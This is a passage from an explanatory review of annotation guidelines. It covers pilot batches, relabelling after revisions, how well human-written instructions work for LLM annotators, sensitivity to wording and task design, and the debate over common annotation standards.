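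Klie and colleagues recommend repeating the cycle until enough batches reach acceptable quality, but an agreement score from a small batch is a shaky basis for that decision. A requester can also stop when a new batch raises no new kind of question. How much this proves depends on the size of the batch. If a type of item makes up a share *r* of the data, the chance that a random batch of *n* items contains at least one is:

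1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a type of comment makes up 1% of the data, the chance that a random sample includes at least one example is about 10% with 10 items, 39% with 50 and 95% with 300. Finding no problems in a batch of 50 is therefore weak evidence that the instructions handle rare cases, and Manam and Quinn make the same criticism of trials that use only a few items. Klie and colleagues advise choosing difficult items, which takes less work than labelling 300 at random.

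Whether rare cases are worth pursuing depends on how people will use the data. If annotators get half of a 1% category wrong, the overall error rate rises by half a percentage point. This may not matter much in training data, but it could in a test where the leading models' scores differ by about that much.

### Labels made under earlier versions

Revising the instructions after the first batch leaves some labels made under the old wording. Klie and colleagues say a requester may need to relabel the earlier items if the instructions have changed too much. In WingIt, if the requester rejects a worker's guess, the software discards any answers that arrived in the meantime.

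A smaller change may affect only a few items. Suppose a requester adds the rule about insults to someone's work after annotators have labelled 2,000 comments, of which 200 contain such insults. Only those 200 need new labels, but the requester has to find them. Checking the comments on which annotators disagreed is a good start, but it will miss any that they all misread in the same way. Labels from a short pilot usually cost little enough to discard.

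To do any of this, the requester has to know which version of the instructions each annotator used. Companies in the automated driving study said that they keep instructions under version control, recording every change and when it took effect. Yet interviewees complained of missing version control, outdated documents and informal changes that reached annotators without training. One described adding a new property and sending finished batches back for correction. Storing a version number with every label would take almost no effort and would let the requester see which batches a change affects.

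Requesters can also avoid some relabelling by delaying decisions about ambiguous items. In structured labelling, a person sorts these items into named groups, such as "insults to someone's work", and the requester can later change the label of a whole group at once. Bragg and colleagues describe this as flexible but expensive. In Revolt, a system that has crowdworkers create the groups, workers must explain and categorise every unresolved item, which Bragg and colleagues consider unaffordable for large datasets. A cheaper version would have annotators tick a box for the few categories that the requester already expects to reconsider.

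## Do instructions written for people work for language models?

Instructions written for people partly work for language models. Models label more accurately when the prompt contains the full instructions a project wrote for its human annotators. But these instructions often leave out what annotators learned in training or from one another, and rewording them or rearranging the task can change a model's labels.

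### What changes when a model does the labelling

In the usual set-up, a program sends the model one item or a small batch at a time, with the instructions in the prompt. The model can read 30 pages of instructions every time without tiring, which few people paid by the item would do. But it can't ask a colleague about a strange comment, and it has no memory of how it labeled a similar one earlier.

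Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give an example of how much people rely on help beyond the written instructions. A research team classified politicians' statements about European summits as claiming credit, sharing it, shifting blame or merely describing events. After several rounds of training and revision, the team's agreement reached an alpha of 0.78. Independent annotators who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the instructions probably left out some of the rules the team used. Like the independent annotators, a model starts with only the written instructions.

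A model that misreads a gap in the instructions may also repeat the mistake across the whole dataset, and the requester gets no more warning than when several people share a misreading. Once someone finds the mistake, though, the requester can easily fix it by adding the missing rule and running the whole set again.

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, to identify fake news among 600 one-sentence claims, sent in 12 batches. One definition of fake news depended on facts about the news outlet, which the claims didn't include. Under that definition, Sonnet in effect made one decision per batch, labelling every claim in four batches "indeterminate" and every claim in the other eight "exclude". When the researchers sent one of the four batches again with the same prompt, all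 50 labels flipped.

Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in late 2025, nine of whom had managed annotation. Five said it was not yet clear how far best practice for human annotators applies to AI. Two of these five also reported that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, but that the errors were often harder to explain. This makes it harder to decide how to fix them.

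### The 2025 case study on disease names

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could use existing annotation guidelines written for people. It used the NCBI Disease Corpus, a set of 793 medical abstracts in which annotators had marked every disease name and sorted the names into four categories. The categories are specific diseases ("Wilson's disease"), classes of diseases ("cancer"), disease names used as modifiers ("breast cancer" in "breast cancer families"), and phrases that name several diseases at once.

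The model was GPT-4o, which is now long superseded. It first worked from a short prompt that named the task and the categories, then from the corpus's full instructions. Next, the researchers imitated how a new human annotator is trained. GPT-4o labelled five abstracts, and a program compared its labels with the gold labels. GPT-4o then wrote a report on the causes of its errors and revised the instructions, clarifying sections or adding examples of difficult cases. In a final version, a human expert revised the instructions using the model's report.

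The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The strict score requires the exact words and the right category, while the lenient score accepts any overlap with the gold label and ignores the category.

| Instructions in the prompt | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Original human instructions | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Revised by the model | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Revised by a human expert | 0.58 | 0.78 |

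GPT-4o could already find most disease names without instructions. It mainly lacked the project's conventions about where a name begins and ends and which category it belongs to, and the instructions and revisions helped most with those. When the expert's version replaced the original instructions, the strict score for modifiers rose from 0.22 to 0.51, but the score for phrases naming several diseases fell from 0.42 to 0.07. The drop is less certain because the sample seems to have contained only about 20 of those phrases.

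Some errors came from conventions that were not in the instructions. The corpus follows MeSH, a medical vocabulary that lists "tumor" as a disease, and the model often left the word unmarked. It also had trouble with "DM" for myotonic dystrophy, for which it expected "MD". About half of the terms it had trouble with were ambiguous abbreviations.

The researchers write that their method took less time and money than fine-tuning (further training a model on labelled examples), but they give no figures.

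### The 2026 study and its revision loop

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, followed this up with newer models and two more medical datasets. BC5CDR marks chemicals and diseases, and BioRED marks several kinds of biomedical term. The table gives strict F1 scores on 100 abstracts per dataset:

| Dataset | Model | Short prompt | Full instructions | Full instructions, little or no reasoning |
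|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| BioRED | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

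The full instructions raised the score in all nine cases. The gain was largest on NCBI Disease, probably because a model can't tell what its unusual categories mean from their names. Categories such as "chemical" and "disease" need much less explanation.

Models that reasoned more before answering also did better with the instructions in every comparison. The advantage was smaller with the short prompt, which fits the idea that reasoning helps a model apply detailed rules. However, only the DeepSeek comparison was between a model with reasoning and one without. The other two compared high and low reasoning settings of the same model.

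The revision loop started from ten abstracts with gold labels:

1. The model labels the abstracts using the current instructions.
2. A program compares its labels with the gold labels and picks the most frequent kind of error.
3. The model compares those errors with cases it got right and writes an explanation of the pattern.
4. It turns the explanation into one general rule with an explicit exception, and inserts the rule into the instructions.
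5. It labels the ten abstracts again. The loop stops when the score is high enough or no longer rises, and the researchers discard a revision that didn't help.

In one run, GPT-5 kept missing classes of disease in lists of symptoms, as in "patients with" followed by several conditions. A new rule about lists cut these misses from seven to one. But the revisions also led the model to mark some phrases it should have left alone.

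On the 100 new abstracts, the loop typically added only 0.01 to 0.03 to the score. The gains were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini, but on none for DeepSeek. The researchers acknowledge that ten abstracts may be too few to base revisions on. They estimate that running the loop on BioRED costs about $4 and takes 28 minutes with GPT-5, or $0.25 and six minutes with Gemini.

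Using a better model seems to have improved scores more than revising the instructions did. With the original instructions for NCBI Disease, GPT-4o scored 0.46 in an earlier study and GPT-5 scored 0.73, although the two studies may not have used the same abstracts. GPT-5 reached 0.76 with the revised instructions, not far below 0.8, the lowest agreement that Kim, Islamaj and colleagues report for the corpus's human annotators. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

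### How much the wording matters

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of content, Mamaev and colleagues had three 2026 models label the same texts under several published definitions of a concept, and under paraphrases that kept a definition's rules. The table gives the range across the three models:

| Concept | Labels changed by a paraphrase | Labels changed by a different definition |
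|---|---|---|
| Protest | 6–12% | 40–47% |
| Assassination | 12–15% | 40–54% |
| Terrorism | 11–14% | 22–41% |
| Hate speech | 1–2% | 3–5% |
| Climate contrarianism | 8–12% | 20–30% |
| Fake news | 5–22% | 14–61% |

Changing a definition always had more effect than paraphrasing did, which is what a requester would want. In one case, a dozen people outside a school called for a board member to resign. All three models counted this as a protest when the definition required three participants, and none did when it required 50.

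The models were less consistent about logic. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that one required the attack to succeed, so every text that met the narrower definition should also have met the broader one. Depending on the model, 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts that met the narrower definition received a different label under the broader one.

The low figures for hate speech are weak evidence that the labels are stable, because the models labelled at most 3.3% of those texts as hate speech under any definition, so there were few positive labels to change. The percentages for protest and assassination may be unusually high because the researchers deliberately included borderline cases.

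Some of the label changes after a paraphrase have causes other than the wording. When the researchers sent Sonnet some of the assassination texts again with the same prompt, 12.2% of its labels changed, about as many as after a paraphrase. For protest, 5.0% changed when the prompt was repeated and 12.0% when it was paraphrased.

The wording of instructions affects people too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the instructions lowered agreement between human annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the tasks were equivalent.

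The design of the task can matter as much as the wording of the instructions. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) kept the definitions constant and had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs. The designs varied whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six, and whether it had to state its confidence. The median kappa between a model's runs was 0.91 with the same design and 0.76 with different designs. A requester who checks a model only by running the same design twice will therefore overestimate how stable its labels are.

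The models labelled the same tweets that people had labelled in Kern and colleagues' experiment with five screen layouts. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech varied 1.9 times as much across the models' designs as across the human ones, and the share labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much. These ratios are rough because the two sets of designs were not identical. More importantly, asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6 percentage points but raised the models' share by almost 3. A pilot with people can reveal a missing rule, but it can't show how a particular model will react to the layout.

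Requesters can still get some general guidance on what to put in a prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 64 prompts built from six components, such as a role for the model, a definition and a cue to reason. Explicit classification rules helped most, raising agreement with human labels by about 3 percentage points, while standardised label wording raised it by about 1.6 points.

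### Did older models read the definitions at all?

Some tests on older or smaller models suggested that they relied on what they already associated with a label. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions so that each label name had the wrong one. On reports of protests, Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, used the name's original meaning 56% of the time and the definition it was given 11% of the time. Fine-tuning on human labels made it use the original meanings more often.

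*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) found that fuller instructions raised the average F1 score of four small models from 0.46 to 0.63 on classifying political events. Reordering definitions is common, but when the researchers reversed the order of the entries without changing their wording, 21% of the labels changed.

Models showed a similar limit when labeling toxicity, a concept covered extensively in their training data. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) first gave nine models only the name of the task. Adding definitions, examples or automatically tuned prompts corrected about 35% of the resulting errors. Giving the models a definition from a different dataset shifted their labels without lowering their reported confidence, so a requester could not use confidence scores to detect the wrong definition.

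The results for protest and assassination suggest that 2026 models respond to definitions much more readily. But a requester whose definition of toxicity differs from the common one should still test whether the model follows it, for example on comments that would get different labels under the two definitions.

### Models as critics of instructions

Because a model has only the written instructions to go on, its mistakes can expose gaps that trained annotators have learned to work around. In Tai and Li's procedure for finding these gaps, a model labels a sample that already has gold labels, and a program finds the categories the model confuses most. A researcher then reads five to ten of the affected texts and decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule was unclear, or the gold label was wrong. The researchers revise only the unclear rules and test the revisions on new texts.

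Tai and Li applied this to instructions for classifying reports of political violence in Pakistan. The instructions defined the category "other" mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. They also told annotators to choose "assassination" for a body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing showed that the killer had targeted that person. After Tai and Li rewrote both entries, Llama 3.3's F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on new reports. Scores averaged over all 12 categories barely changed, as one would expect from two small changes.

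The decision about gold labels is an important safeguard because a fully automatic loop that rewrites the instructions to match the gold labels could turn inconsistencies in those labels into rules. In the same dataset, for example, near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different gold labels.

Some revisions helped only one model. Tai and Li revised the instructions about claiming credit after studying Gemma 4's errors, which raised Gemma's score for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. They did not test whether people applied any of the revised instructions more consistently.

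Models can also review instructions before anyone starts labelling. *Thomson* (2026) describes a three-step process for instructions that human experts will use. A model drafts them from the task definition, the labels and known difficult cases, a person revises the draft against a list of eight kinds of flaw, and a model checks the revised version for the same flaws. A person does the revision partly because some flaws, such as unconscious bias, need human judgement. This should save experts from spending a trial round on obvious gaps, though a model can't determine how the requester wants borderline cases labelled.

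Human annotators remain a good source of questions about unclear instructions. In the project behind *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 items per dataset before the main round. The team collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and added those answers to the instructions. To improve the models' prompts, the team instead had a model analyse wrong answers on 200 labelled items. Asking questions lets annotators raise doubts before they make mistakes, whereas analysing wrong answers requires gold labels to find the mistakes first.

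Kim, Kim and Aizawa note that there is no standard procedure for checking the quality of instruction documents, whoever revises them. They could judge their own revisions only by the resulting labels, and they warn that a revision may have side effects. They suggest developing checks for consistency and for rules that are too broad.

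## Why has no common standard taken hold?

Researchers and companies have little to gain from following a common standard, and nobody has shown that one would improve labels. These explanations have more support than the idea that advice is hard to find. There is also disagreement about whether annotation tasks are similar enough for a common standard to be worth having.

### Scattered advice

Klie and colleagues found that most books and articles cover quality management briefly, as part of a general account of annotation. The advice is also spread across academic fields. In November and December 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in North America, half of whom had worked on legal projects. All ten had labelled data, and nine had managed annotation. Two said they had struggled to find best practice for their tasks, and one of them, a data scientist, joked that political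 scientists had been comparing items in pairs for years and hiding the method from everyone else.

Even people who review the research can miss relevant work. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) surveys findings from several disciplines, but its subsection on instructions cites only two empirical studies. It omits Wu and Quinn's experiment on MTurk and Rädsch and colleagues' much larger one on surgical images, although both were already public.

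The price of formal standards is a weaker explanation. ISO/IEC 5259-4, the paid standard with a clause on labelling, came out only in July 2024, and its price is probably small beside the cost of a large annotation project. Free advice hasn't been adopted much more widely. Amazon and ProPublica both told requesters to run a pilot first, yet only about one dataset team in five reports one. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said they often saw project teams ignore practices that they considered well documented.

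### Few tests of the advice

A requester who finds the advice still can't tell which parts are worth paying for. Klie and colleagues warn that extensive quality management can be expensive and that its funding comes out of the same limited budget as the labels. They leave measuring the effect of each practice to future work. Beck notes that many studies of annotation used simulated labels or synthetic data, or looked for effects afterwards, instead of running planned experiments.

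Ramírez's doctoral thesis, *Strategies for addressing performance concerns and bias* (2021), describes crowdsourcing as still more "art" than science. Requesters find a working design by trial and error, often relying on intuition because guidance has not kept up with more complex tasks.

Lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because measuring agreement between annotators became common despite its known weaknesses. Researchers evidently adopt some practices without proof that they work, so it also matters whether a practice benefits the researchers who adopt it.

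### What researchers get credit for

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI developers get credit for new models and little for good data. In 2020 the researchers interviewed 53 technical leads, founders and developers (23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries) who worked on problems such as cancer and landslide detection. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem causes others later. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use because of specks of dust.

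Such problems usually came to light late, with few warning signs. A team that skips a pilot may therefore publish its dataset or release its product before anyone notices the problems. However, the study covers every kind of data problem, and the interviewees worked in high-stakes fields where good data is often scarce, so the 92% figure does not show how often poor instructions cause harm.

Peer review also gives researchers a reason to focus on agreement. Seven of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees calculated it. Four acknowledged that high agreement does not mean labels are correct, but interviewees felt they often needed a high score for others to accept their labels. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers should be doing.

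Less familiar checks get much less attention. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of over 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported testing whether annotators gave the same item the same label twice. Most of those papers probably involved no annotation, but about half of dataset papers report agreement between annotators. One interviewee didn't know whether anyone had ever done the repeat check.

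Reviewers at leading venues seem to ask few questions about agreement scores. Klie and colleagues audited papers published at such venues and found no confidence intervals for agreement scores. Of the 91 scores that teams had calculated from only part of a dataset, just over half were based on 200 items or fewer. Klie and colleagues recommend at least about 500, which gives a margin of roughly 0.05 either way when agreement is 0.8.

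Ramírez and colleagues heard a similar complaint from experts they interviewed about their reporting checklist, one of whom estimated that a researcher could tick 30% of the boxes and still publish. Space may matter too. In the papers the team examined, 66% of the long ones reported the instructions explicitly, compared with 36% of the short ones, although there were only 28 short papers. Klie and colleagues point out that omissions can also spread, because new teams model their work on established datasets.

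### How companies work

Companies answer to clients instead of reviewers, and their practice is harder to study because they rarely publish their data. The best evidence here comes from automated driving, in two 2025 papers by Saeeda and colleagues. *RE for AI in Practice* covers what goes into instructions, and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* covers errors. Both report 19 interviews with 20 people in two European countries and the UK, and their lists of interviewees are identical. They almost certainly use the same interviews and count as one piece of evidence.

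| Employer | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Annotation company | Annotation expert, perception expert, quality expert |
| Two suppliers of safety software | Machine learning expert, data scientist, researcher |
| Vehicle manufacturer | Machine learning expert, validation expert, data engineer, researcher |
| Quality assurance company | Quality expert, interviewed twice |
| Supplier of digital systems | Head of research, two research engineers |
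| Three universities and a research institute | Five researchers |

The list adds up to 19 people, so the researchers may have counted the quality expert twice. It includes many specialists but apparently no ordinary annotators.

Several interviewees said the industry lacked shared rules. The annotation company's quality expert said buyers find it hard to compare suppliers because there is no universal benchmark. A research engineer said every company follows its own guideline. A lack of shared frameworks or standards was the third most common reason interviewees gave for inconsistent labels, after ambiguous instructions and disagreement between annotators.

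The companies combine formal standards, such as the ISO/IEC 5259 series and ISO 26262 (vehicle safety), with their own protocols. Two interviewees described adherence to international standards as inconsistent. Yet Saeeda and colleagues write that shared standards have produced a high degree of consensus about process across regions.

The standards may cover the process and leave the labelling rules to each company. ISO 26262 can require a manufacturer to manage safety risks, but it doesn't specify whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, a question that some teams had left open. Uneven use may also reflect timing, because ISO/IEC 5259-4 had been out for only about two months when the first interviews took place.

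Some companies have trouble sharing rules even within a single project. One researcher said that vehicle manufacturers define the requirements, which may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. A manufacturer's employee said that teams labelling their own data may pass on details in meetings without writing them down. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep written instructions private, since these can reveal what a client's product is supposed to recognise.

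### The case for a common standard

Supporters of a standard hope it would make labels easier to compare and reuse. Six of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to use existing labels or instructions, including some they had helped create. Harvey and colleagues also cite a review of text collections labelled for negation. A third of the collections had no instructions and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones, so nobody could combine the collections.

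The main obstacle for the interviewees was that projects defined the same concept differently. A standard for writing instructions would not remove that obstacle, because two teams could both follow it and still disagree about whether an insult to someone's edits is toxic, though readers could at least see the disagreement.

A standard could also save work. The annotation expert in the driving interviews said that preparing annotators separately for each project takes time and doesn't scale. A researcher at one of the suppliers wanted structured templates so that teams would stop "reinventing guidelines for every project". Saeeda and colleagues recommend templates with a fixed structure, quality criteria and examples, which each project adapts. They expect templates to shorten training and reduce misreadings, but did not test this.

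One argument for a standard is fairness, since workers can lose pay over rules that nobody wrote down. A standard could require requesters to state in advance the grounds for rejecting work. Requesters have a reason not to do this alone, because workers in Wu and Quinn's experiment were much less likely to accept a task that explained those grounds. Applying the rule to every requester would remove this disadvantage only if workers had turned the task down because other tasks looked easier.

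Workers might also do better work if a standard required requesters to explain a task's purpose. A machine learning expert in the driving interviews reported that annotators often said they could do better if they knew what the labels were for.

### The case against

Beck argues that existing best practices are "highly task- and data-specific", so general guidelines may be difficult to develop. For example, annotators labelled a tweet as hateful less often when it followed a more hateful one, which is a good reason to show items in random order. But some projects use a model to select the next item to label, based on which label would be most useful for training it, and they would lose that benefit with a random order.

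A standard can take hold when it covers a narrower task, such as occupation coding, in which people assign survey respondents' jobs to categories in a fixed list. Guidance from 1994 recommended that two coders work independently and an expert settle their differences, and Beck reports that many still consider this best practice. Agreeing on a method was probably easier because the task changes little from one survey to the next. But a later study found that experts agreed with laypeople about as often as with each other, which casts doubt on how much the expert adds.

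Shared rules can also fail when teams apply them in a new place. One driving team used a set of categories from the United States that didn't include trams. A local team could add trams, but rare events are harder to list in advance. A quality expert said in an interview that trying to define unusual cases only uncovers more exceptions.

A standard could also make instructions longer without improving the labels. A perception expert at the annotation company complained that annotators should not have to read 140 pages. In Rädsch and colleagues' experiment, longer text alone did not measurably improve the labels. If a standard required a section on every topic, many requesters would probably add text even on topics where annotators make no mistakes. This objection applies less to a standard that requires requesters to test their instructions, since a test can also show which passages are unnecessary.

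Beck also leaves open whether requesters should use very strict instructions to remove disagreement among annotators or preserve that disagreement in the data. A standard that judged instructions by annotator agreement would settle the question in favour of uniform labels.

### Standardising the documentation and testing

A compromise is to standardise what requesters must test and document, but let them write the instructions as they like. Ramírez and colleagues' checklist takes this approach to crowdsourcing experiments, listing what to report without prescribing a design. Klie and colleagues also favour a checklist, and advise each project to rank the possible quality measures to suit its circumstances.

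The table outlines what such a standard could contain. It combines these proposals with Saeeda and colleagues' advice on version control. The last row follows from Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive and descriptive tasks.

| The standard would require | The requester would decide |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, with a version number for each batch of labels | What the rules say and how long they are |
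| A pilot, with a record of what changed afterwards | Who takes part and how many rounds to run |
| Any agreement score, with the number of items and a confidence interval | What score is good enough for the task |
| The grounds for rejecting work | What those grounds are |
| Whether annotators should apply the requester's view or their own | Which of the two to ask for |

This would avoid most of the objections about differences between tasks. Companies could show the documents to clients without publishing them, which would help buyers compare suppliers. If the records were public, researchers could also study how changes in wording relate to results, although they would need experiments to establish cause.

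Companies could share a vocabulary for errors too. Saeeda and colleagues asked four senior practitioners to review their list of 18 types of annotation error. A manufacturer's safety expert compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that engineers already use, and a supplier's machine learning engineer saw it as a checklist for setting up new projects. All four reviews were favourable, but they don't show that using the list prevents errors.

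Teams would have as little incentive to follow a documentation standard as they have to follow the existing advice. Most organisers of medical imaging competitions left out their labelling instructions even though the society's guideline called for them. A team could also meet the standard in full with poor instructions, although an honest pilot would probably expose their gaps.

The experts interviewed by Ramírez and colleagues thought researchers would need to see the checklist's benefits and find it easy to use before adopting it. One imagined a tool that would take a task's ID and the requester's login details and create an online repository with all the information. Ramírez and colleagues had not yet built such a tool or tested whether their checklist makes experiments easier to reproduce. They suggest that evidence of better reproducibility could help persuade researchers to adopt the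 checklist.
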